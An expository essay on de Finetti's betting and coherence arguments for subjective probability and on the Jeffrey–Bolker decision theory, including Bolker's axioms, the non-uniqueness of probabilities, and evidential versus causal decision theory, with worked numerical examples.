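De Finetti measured conditional probability with a bet that the parties call off if its condition fails. A bet on A given B pays 1 if both happen and nothing if B happens without A. If B fails, the buyer gets her money back. Her price for this bet is P(A given B), and coherence requires the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B).

Suppose that P(B) = 0.5 and P(A given B) = 0.6, but that she prices "A and B" at 0.2 instead of 0.3.

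| | A and B | B without A | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the bet on "A and B" for 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Buy the called-off bet for 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Buy 0.6 of a bet on B for 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Total** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** |

These prices are all set at a single time, so they don't determine what she should believe after she learns that B is true. The philosopher David Lewis later supplied an argument that her new price for A should equal her earlier price for A given B. Suppose she prices B at 0.5 and A given B at 0.6, but is committed to pricing A at 0.5 once she learns B. An opponent sells her the called-off bet for 0.6 and, if B is true, buys it back for 0.5. He also sells her, for 0.05, a bet that pays 0.1 if B is true. If B is true, she loses 0.1 on the first bet and gains 0.05 on the second. If B is false, she gets a refund on the first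 and loses 0.05 on the second. Either way, she loses 0.05 overall.

The price of a called-off bet can differ from the belief it is supposed to measure. In an example Hájek adapts from Colin Howson, you may think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never know. But you would pay a high price for a bet that you will find out, which is called off if they aren't spying, because you will know about the spying by the time the bet can be settled.

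### Two routes without a bookmaker

In *La prévision* de Finetti admitted that a definition based on bets was perhaps artificial, and he began with comparisons between events instead. He had first published axioms for these in 1931:

- Of any two events, one is more probable than the other or they are equally probable.
- These comparisons are transitive.
- A certain event is more probable than any uncertain one, and an impossible event is less probable.
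- If red is more probable than blue, then "red or green" is more probable than "blue or green". The same holds for any event that is incompatible with both of the events compared.

If we can also divide the possibilities into, say, ten equally probable cases, an event that is as probable as three of them together has probability 0.3. Without such a division, a ranking of events can satisfy all the axioms and still match no assignment of probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found such a ranking in 1959, for the events formed from five basic cases. Savage built on de Finetti's axioms, and Savage's richness axiom, P6, supplies the division.

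In de Finetti's later method, a person announces a number d for each event and pays a penalty of (1 − d)² if the event happens and d² if it doesn't. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, explains that de Finetti came to prefer this method because betting against a bookmaker is a game in which either side may exploit what the other doesn't know. With the penalty, a person minimizes her expected payment by announcing her actual degree of belief. Someone who believes E to degree 0.7 can expect to pay 0.21 if she announces 0.7, but 0.25 if she announces 0.9.

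The penalty gives another test of coherence. If she announces 0.6 for both E and not-E, she pays 0.16 for the one that is true and 0.36 for the one that is false, a total of 0.52 whether or not E happens. If she had announced 0.5 for both, she would have paid only 0.50. De Finetti called announcements coherent if no others would cost less in every case, and the coherent announcements are again those that obey the laws of probability. But the method can't measure incoherent beliefs. Someone who believed both E and not-E to degree 0.6 would expect to pay least by announcing 0.5 for each, so her announcements wouldn't reveal her incoherence.

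### What the prices leave out

Unlike Ramsey and Savage, de Finetti took the value of money for granted instead of deriving utilities. He assumed that in everyday affairs, where the stakes are small compared with a person's wealth, each extra lira is worth about the same to her. He knew this fails for large sums, but Berkovitz reports that he wanted to leave utility out until he needed it, because he considered the concept of probability secure and the concept of utility doubtful.

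Ramsey complained that people don't think hard about trivial bets. Gillies replies that we can choose a stake small enough to be harmless but large enough to make someone think, and that a £1 bet on tomorrow's rain is far more realistic than Ramsey's ranking of all possible worlds. That seems right for measuring a belief about rain. But a full decision theory also needs a measure of how much the outcomes matter, and de Finetti's prices don't measure what a dry day is worth to a farmer.

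He also required a single exact price for each event. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed that people could buy a bet at one price, sell it only at a higher one, and not trade at prices in between. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, describe the reply that de Finetti and Savage gave in 1962. In their example, a hundred tickets cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and each pays 100 if A happens. Another hundred tickets at the same prices each pay 100 if A doesn't happen. Someone with a single probability of 0.63 for A buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it. Someone with a lower price of 0.53 and an upper price of 0.73 buys only 53 and 27, and ends up with 90 less than the first person whether or not A happens.

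Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the assumption that Smith's bettor would judge each ticket separately. The twenty tickets she leaves out cost 910 in total and are certain to pay 1,000, so if she considered them together she would see that she should buy them. De Finetti and Savage therefore didn't show that she needs a single price.

### De Finetti's other theorem

The name "de Finetti's representation theorem" usually refers to a result that has nothing to do with preferences. It concerns events such as the tosses of a coin of unknown bias. A person regards the tosses as exchangeable if their order makes no difference to her, so that heads, heads, tails is exactly as probable as tails, heads, heads. If she regards an infinite sequence of tosses this way, then her probability for any particular series of n tosses with k heads is

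P = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ),

where F is a probability distribution over the numbers θ from 0 to 1. Her opinions are the same as if she thought that the coin had a fixed chance θ of landing heads and was unsure what it was.

The theorem lets de Finetti explain talk of unknown chances without believing in them, and explain how someone can learn from frequencies. If F is uniform, two heads in a row have probability ⅓ and three have probability ¼. So her price for a bet on heads at the third toss, called off unless the first two land heads, is ¾.

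### Must bets that are fair singly be fair together?

The Dutch book argument for additivity assumes that a person who accepts each of three bets will accept all three together. Hájek imagines someone who needs a bus ticket and is offered two bets. Neither would win her enough to buy the ticket, so each is worth little to her, but together they could cover the fare. Placing one bet can also change the chances of winning another. In Hájek's example, he is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour he should be less confident about her mood.

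Skyrms, in *Coherence*, answers that the theorem doesn't depend on what happens when we physically combine prizes. Mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol makes less than two quarts, but this doesn't refute arithmetic. If we state the payoffs in utility, a bet that pays 1 if A or B happens has the same payoff in every case as the sum of a bet on A and a bet on B, because that is how we defined the sum. The payoffs already include the value of the bus ticket, so it no longer matters.

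This is a good answer, but de Finetti can't use it without a measure of utility. The usual way to get one is a representation theorem like Ramsey's, but as Hájek observes, that theorem already yields probabilities, which would make the Dutch book argument unnecessary. The quadratic penalty has the same problem, because it adds up penalties for different events. Berkovitz thinks that de Finetti used small sums of money only as a convenient way to show an advantage that coherence has everywhere. That may well have been his view, but the betting argument shows this advantage only where the value of money is close to linear.

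### Sure gains from incoherent prices

Hájek also points out that incoherent prices can guarantee a profit. The person who priced A, B and "A or B" at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 lost 0.1 by buying the first two bets and selling the third. She regards the opposite trades as fair too, and if someone offers them to her, she gains 0.1 whatever happens. Why, then, should the possible loss count against her prices more than the possible gain counts in their favour?

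Berkovitz replies that she doesn't need incoherent prices to make this gain. If she raises her price for "A or B" to 0.7, her prices become coherent. She will still sell the bets on A and B for 0.4 and 0.3 and buy "A or B" for 0.6, so she still gains 0.1. But she will now refuse to sell "A or B" for 0.6, which is how she lost money before. This seems to me a complete answer as far as money is concerned.

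### Is avoiding a loss a reason for belief?

Most people never meet a bookmaker who tries to exploit them, and anyone who does can decline to bet. Even if incoherent people did lose money, this might show only that incoherence is imprudent. The philosopher David Christensen remarked that if a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability, breaking them would be unwise, but the torture would not make it epistemically irrational.

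Skyrms follows Ramsey in treating the loss as a symptom of inconsistent values. Suppose A and B can't both be true. Someone who will pay a total of 0.7 for separate bets on A and B, but values a bet on "A or B" at 0.6, values the same payoffs differently depending on how they are described. This is a fault even if she never bets. Hájek doubts that it is always an inconsistency, because she may not have noticed that the two descriptions are equivalent. Christensen also worries that if someone is more confident of P than of "P or Q", the mistake seems to lie in her beliefs, and it is odd to explain it as a fault in how she values bets.

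Berkovitz thinks this reading of de Finetti is wrong. He interprets de Finetti as treating probabilities as instruments for coping with uncertainty. Any incoherent set of probabilities is a worse instrument than some coherent set, whatever happens, and for an instrumentalist that alone makes the incoherent probabilities defective as opinions. On this interpretation, the distinction between practical and epistemic reasons assumes what de Finetti denied. The interpretation also explains why he gave probabilities only to events we can verify, since bets on other events would never be settled.

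The drawback is that many ordinary beliefs fall outside the theory. Gillies, who accepts bets as a measure of belief in many cases, thinks they cannot measure belief in a universal scientific law. Someone who isn't an instrumentalist will also still want to know what is wrong with incoherent beliefs, apart from whether they are useful. Skyrms's account is more persuasive for that reader, but it depends on a link between belief and how people value bets that Christensen rejects.

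### Infinitely many events

Coherence requires additivity only for finitely many events. Most mathematicians also assume countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite sequences of incompatible events. De Finetti refused to make it a law of probability.

In a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, every number has the same probability. If that probability were 0.001, any 1,001 numbers would have a total probability above 1. Any other positive probability leads to the same problem, so each number must have probability 0. Countable additivity then implies that the probability of drawing some number is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, or 0, although some number is certain to be drawn. Countable additivity therefore rules out the opinion that such a lottery is fair, but de Finetti saw nothing wrong with that opinion.

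In 1930 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet objected that de Finetti's examples became meaningless once one assumed countable additivity. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini, de Finetti replied that mathematicians may define "measure" as they like, but their definition of weight can't change how a pair of scales works. In his view, probability also has a meaning before anyone writes down axioms for it.

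Someone who believes in the fair lottery is open to a kind of Dutch book. She will give away a ticket on every number, and must then pay 1 on whichever number is drawn. But this takes infinitely many bets, and de Finetti's definition of coherence covers only finite sets. There is a reason for this restriction. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006) note in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, an infinite sum of gains and losses may have no value, or a value that depends on the order in which we add them.

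Hájek cites an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth eating, but eating all of them would be a disaster. Similarly, an infinite set of bets may be unacceptable even if each bet in it is acceptable.

Finite additivity has problems of its own, even for a single gamble. Suppose a ticket pays 1/n if the number n comes up. Someone who believes the lottery is fair must value this ticket at 0, because for any positive amount, she gives probability 1 to the ticket paying less. She will therefore give it away, and lose something whichever number comes up. De Finetti's definition permits this, because for payoffs of this kind a loss counts as guaranteed only if she is bound to lose at least some fixed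 positive amount.

De Finetti found a stranger consequence in 1930. Suppose one number is drawn from each of two such lotteries. If she learns that the first number is 5,000, she will give probability 1 to the second being larger, because only 5,000 of the infinitely many numbers are not. The same holds for any other first number. But if she learns the second number instead, she will give probability 1 to the first being larger, whatever the second is. Before she learns either number, she can't give probability 1 to both outcomes. So for at least one of the two bets, her price now is lower than the price she already knows she would set after seeing one of the numbers.

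## How Jeffrey and Bolker derive belief and desire from preferences between propositions

Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all measured belief by attaching prizes to propositions and asking which arrangement a person prefers. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey dropped the prizes and asked only which propositions a person would rather learn to be true.

### Preferring one piece of news to another

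Jeffrey treats acts, states and consequences all as propositions, whereas Savage kept them separate. "I quit smoking", "I live a long life" and "I quit smoking and live a long life" are each a set of possible worlds, and a person can have beliefs and desires about any of them. A person prefers A to B if they would welcome the news that A is true more than the news that B is true. Acts differ from other propositions only in that the person can make them true.

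Jeffrey called his measure of how welcome the news would be desirability. If A₁, A₂ and so on are incompatible and cover all the ways in which A could be true, then

Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ given A).

Jeffrey's theory easily handles the case of the smoker, which was a problem for Savage's. The formula weights the desirabilities of a long life and a short one by their probabilities given each act, so quitting is more desirable than smoking, and the smoker doesn't need to find states that are independent of what she does.

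The agent also doesn't need final consequences. Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of a consequence. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a swimmer might get cramp, and that a swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely the agent thinks these things are. Jeffrey's theory treats the swim as a proposition whose desirability is an average over the ways it could turn out, and the desirability of each of those ways is an average of the same kind.

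The theory also avoids absurd acts and gambles, such as those that make the weather depend on a coin toss, because Jeffrey combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not". A person could receive the news "sunshine or snow", and it wouldn't change the relative probabilities she gives to sunshine and snow. According to Broome, Jeffrey considered avoiding such acts and gambles the main advantage of his theory. The theory also helps with Allais's gambles, because it can treat winning nothing after turning down a fortune as a proposition in its own right, without requiring any other act to produce it.

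### Bolker's axioms

Jeffrey's formula takes probabilities and desirabilities as given. The mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions under which both can be derived from preferences alone. He proved the theorem in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and interpreted it for Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

The propositions must form a Boolean algebra, so if A and B are in it, "not A" and "A or B" are too. The algebra must be complete, meaning that it contains the disjunction of any set of incompatible propositions, even an infinite set. It must also be atomless, meaning that we can always divide a possible proposition into narrower ones, for example by adding how some coin would land. No proposition therefore describes just a single world. The person ranks every proposition except the impossible one, which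 no one could ever learn was true.

Her ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means roughly that if a series of propositions closes in on A, their places in the ranking close in on A's place. Bolker added two further axioms:

- **Averaging:** if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks between them, or level with both if they are level.
- **Impartiality:** a test for whether two equally ranked propositions are equally probable gives the same answer whichever third proposition we use.

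Suppose a woman is waiting to hear where her firm will send her, and she prefers Paris to Leeds. Averaging requires her to rank "Leeds or Paris" above Leeds and below Paris. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom has a similar consequence for lotteries, but Broome explains that it demands much more, because it covers mixtures in any proportion. In Jeffrey's theory, the probabilities of Leeds and Paris already fix the proportion.

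Averaging excludes probabilities of zero. If Paris had probability 0, "Leeds or Paris" would be just as good as Leeds. Bolker therefore left out any proposition to which the person gives probability 0, so his theorem cannot cover de Finetti's fair lottery over all the whole numbers, where each number has probability 0.

To see how the test in Impartiality works, suppose that Leeds and Hull are each worth 2 and Paris is worth 10, and that their probabilities are 0.1 for Leeds, 0.3 for Hull and 0.1 for Paris. Then "Leeds or Paris" is worth 6, but "Hull or Paris" is worth only 4, because on learning it she would think Hull three times as likely as Paris. The two disjunctions would be worth the same only if Leeds and Hull were equally probable. Impartiality says that if she ranks the disjunctions equally, she must still do so when we replace Paris with Rome, or with a city she dreads, as long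 as she doesn't rank the new city equally with Leeds and Hull.

Savage's P4 serves the same purpose, since it requires that the size of a prize not affect which event a person would rather stake it on. Broome finds the two axioms equally unsatisfactory. Each test makes sense only if people weight values by probabilities, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. Jeffrey acknowledged this, writing of Impartiality, "The axiom is there because we need it" (1965 edition, p. 147, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He added that our prior belief in the result we want to deduce from the axiom is what justifies it. The encyclopedia argues that any reasonable person would satisfy Impartiality anyway, but its argument, the one about Paris, persuades only those who already weigh news by its probability.

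### Desirability as a quotient

By Bolker's theorem, if the preferences satisfy these conditions, there are two measures, P and V, such that a person prefers A to B exactly when V(A)/P(A) is greater than V(B)/P(B). P is her probability function. V is the product of probability and desirability, and it can be negative. Both are additive, so when A and B are incompatible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) and V(A or B) = V(A) + V(B). "Leeds or Paris" has a V of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and a P of 0.2, so its desirability is 1.2/0.2 = 6.

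Bolker (2000), in *An Existence Theorem for the Logic of Decision*, explains the proof with the function

J(x, A) = x · P(A) − V(A).

This is the amount by which A falls short of x, weighted by A's probability. It increases with x and is zero when x equals the desirability of A. Averaging follows. At x = 2, J is 0 for Leeds and −0.8 for Paris, so it is negative for "Leeds or Paris". At x = 10, J is 0.8 for Leeds and 0 for Paris, so it is positive for "Leeds or Paris". J for "Leeds or Paris" must therefore reach zero somewhere between 2 and 10.

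Bolker proved the converse, that any suitably continuous ranking that satisfies Averaging comes from some family of measures, one for each x, that increase with x in this way. But Averaging alone doesn't guarantee that these measures have the form x · P − V. Leeds and Hull might count equally when we join each to Paris but unequally when we join each to Rome, and then no single probability function could describe how much they count.

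The key step in the proof is that Impartiality holds exactly when the space containing all these measures is two-dimensional. Every measure in the family is then a combination of the same two measures, and P and V can serve as those two. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk with the same title as Jeffrey's book, likened Impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The theory may therefore not have eliminated gambles as completely as Jeffrey hoped, although it never requires anyone to rank a gamble she considers impossible.

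### One ranking, several probabilities

Any combination of P and V in this two-dimensional space, not just P itself, could be the person's probability function if it is positive for every proposition and gives certainty the value 1. Suppose one of A, B and C must be true, and worlds otherwise differ only in coin tosses that don't matter to her. We multiply each probability by 1 + Des/4 and divide each desirability by the same factor.

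| | Probability | Desirability | Factor | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 4/3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | −4 |

All her preferences stay the same. For example, the desirability of "A or B" falls from about 0.86 to about 0.71, but it is still between those of A and B. However, A is now more probable than B, when before it was less probable. Savage would settle which is more probable by asking whether she would rather stake a prize on A or on B. In Jeffrey's theory, winning the prize if A is true is another proposition, and she may not think it possible.

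The preferences do fix the relative probabilities of propositions that she ranks level, because these get the same factor. The general rule is

P′(X) = P(X) · (c · Des(X) + d),

Des′(X) = (a · Des(X) + b)/(c · Des(X) + d),

where ad − bc is positive. The factor c · Des(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X that she ranks, and must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true. Mathematicians call the change in desirability a fractional linear transformation. In the example, a and d are 1, b is 0 and c is ¼. If c is 0, only the zero and the unit of desirability change, as in the other theories.

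The probabilities are unique, however, if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. In that case c has to be 0, because any other value would make the factor negative for some proposition. Other theories usually exclude such preferences because of the St. Petersburg paradox. If there are prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, we can construct a gamble that gives them chances of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and its expected utility is infinite. Jeffrey's theory doesn't let us assign those chances, so it can allow unlimited desirabilities.

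But this doesn't help much with the uniqueness problem. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks a version of the paradox gives people good reason not to have such preferences. Broome adds that nobody has found an intuitive description of what is special about these preferences.

### Two repairs, and whether the theory needs them

Once we have fixed the zero and the unit of desirability, a definite probability for A would determine the remaining unknown, c. Joyce finds c by asking about belief directly. He assumes that the person also ranks propositions by her confidence in them, and that this ranking satisfies de Finetti's axioms for comparative probability and some further conditions from the mathematician C. Villegas. If she is exactly as confident of A as of "B is true and two tosses of a fair coin don't both land heads", then A has ¾ of B's probability. A's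 probability is therefore 0.3, and the original numbers are right.

Joyce needs two more axioms to connect confidence with preference. One applies when an agent prefers Z to X and considers X at least as good as Y, but ranks "X or Z" below "Y or Z". X then lowers the desirability of the disjunction more than Y does, although X is no worse than Y, so the agent must be more confident of X than of Y. With these two axioms, the probabilities are unique, and so is desirability once we choose its zero and unit.

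Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, gets the same uniqueness from preferences alone. He adds conditionals of the form "if A, then X" to the propositions that the person ranks, and sets the probability of each conditional equal to the probability of X given A. Joyce objects that the proof assumes, as Bradley's reconstruction of Ramsey also does, that for any X and Y there is some Z that makes "Y and Z" exactly as good as X. This is hard to believe when X is wonderful and Y is a catastrophe.

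Joyce thinks every theory that yields unique probabilities relies on something equally implausible, such as Savage's constant acts. He also denies that preferences should determine all of a person's beliefs. If they did, someone with mild desires might be unable to have an opinion about which of two propositions was more probable, and could acquire one just by wanting things more strongly. But even a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could think some events were unlikely.

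The example of the Buddhist is convincing, but if we accept it, we have to assume separately that belief obeys the laws of probability, which Ramsey and Savage wanted to derive from preference. Joyce proves that a person's preferences, if bounded, can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms even though her confidence breaks those laws, provided it breaks them only where her preferences don't determine how confident she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the need for this separate assumption may be one of the main reasons why economists, who traditionally trust only evidence from preferences, have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory.

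### When good news is a bad choice

The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory is that it confuses evidence with causes. Broome illustrates this with a prisoners' dilemma from David Lewis. You and your twin must each act nice or nasty, and each of you cares only about your own payoff. The table gives your payoffs.

| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You act nice | 5 | 0 |
| You act nasty | 7 | 1 |

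You and your twin think so much alike that, whatever you do, there is a 0.9 chance that she does the same. Acting nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But acting nasty gets you 2 more than acting nice if your twin acts nice, and 1 more if she acts nasty. Your act is evidence of what she does but doesn't influence it, so most people conclude that you should act nasty. A follower of Savage can treat the twin's acts as states whose probabilities don't depend on yours, and acting nasty then has the higher expected utility whatever those probabilities are.

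The same problem arises in cases without twins. Broome describes a worker deciding whether to join a union. The worker would get the benefits the union wins even if he didn't join and pay dues, but he knows that others think much as he does. Broome also describes a government that can raise employment by expanding the money supply, but only if the public doesn't expect it to. If the government does expand the money supply, people have probably predicted this, and the result is inflation. Jeffrey's formula therefore favours leaving the money supply alone, although expanding it is better whatever people expect.

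Jeffrey changed his mind about such cases more than once. The second edition of his book (1983) has a section on ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming you have finally decided on it. Suppose you have decided to act nice. Your twin has probably decided the same, so switching to nasty at the last moment would be worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, and you wouldn't ratify your decision. If you have decided to act nasty, switching to nice would be worth only 0.5, so you would stay with nasty. Ratifiability gives the answer most people want, but it assumes that your twin's act is correlated with your decision and not with what you finally do.

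Jeffrey later doubted this solution. He argued that these cases are not real decisions, because the person has too much evidence about how her acts correlate with the state of the world. This is hard to accept in the case of the worker, who plainly has to decide whether to join.

Broome rejects the theory as a guide to choice but keeps it as a theory of value. You ought to act nasty, but it would be better for you if you acted nice, and you would be right to be pleased if you somehow learned that you were going to act nice. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they are likely to bring about, does not include this sense of "better".

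Joyce keeps Jeffrey's formula for choice too, but changes the probabilities in it. He replaces the probability that your twin acts nice given that you do with the probability that she acts nice on the supposition that you were to act nice. This probability is the same on the supposition that you were to act nasty. If you think she is as likely to act nice as nasty, acting nice is worth 2.5 and acting nasty is worth 4.

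According to Joyce, causal decision theorists need Jeffrey's formula because it gives the same answer however we divide up the possibilities. "You both act nice" could turn out well or badly in many ways, so it is not a final consequence, and its value has to be an average over those ways. Savage's formula is sure to be right only when each outcome settles everything the person cares about, and outcomes in real choices almost never do. Joyce concludes that "all value is news value", and that causal and evidential decision theorists disagree only about which kind of supposition to use when evaluating acts.

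Neither reply affects Bolker's theorem, because the theorem concerns how people rank news, not what they should do. But both make the ranking harder to observe. Someone who follows either reply acts nasty while preferring the news that she acts nice, so we can no longer infer her ranking from her choices.

### Beliefs about one's own choices

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) defend the Jeffrey–Bolker framework separately from any rule for choosing. They start from the idea that an agent is part of the physical world. They require a model of her to contain every proposition she can consider, including those about herself (richness), and to leave out whatever she thinks impossible (austerity).

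They argue that Savage's theory fails both. Its states contain no propositions such as "I will choose this act", so she has no degrees of belief in them. She must also rank absurd acts, such as one that starts a nuclear war if it rains. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, she has degrees of belief about her own acts and ranks only what she considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses some doubt that having degrees of belief about her own acts is an advantage, because she then seems to assess her options from the outside.

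A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objected that Savage's theory can also be rich if we stretch the meanings of "state", "act" and "consequence", and that Jeffrey and Bolker require preferences over a more structured set of objects. The first point is true, but it worsens another problem with Savage's theory. If the states include what the agent chooses, she must imagine the consequences of an act in states where she chooses something else.

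Austerity causes its own difficulty. Someone who is certain that she will act nice gives acting nasty a probability of 0, so it drops out of her ranking and she can't ask whether it would have been better. In the discussion of the post, the answer to a similar worry was that remarks about what we should have done are often about the future. A person who picks one of two rooms and finds that the money was in the other learns something about which room to try next time. This answer doesn't cover choices that a person makes only once.
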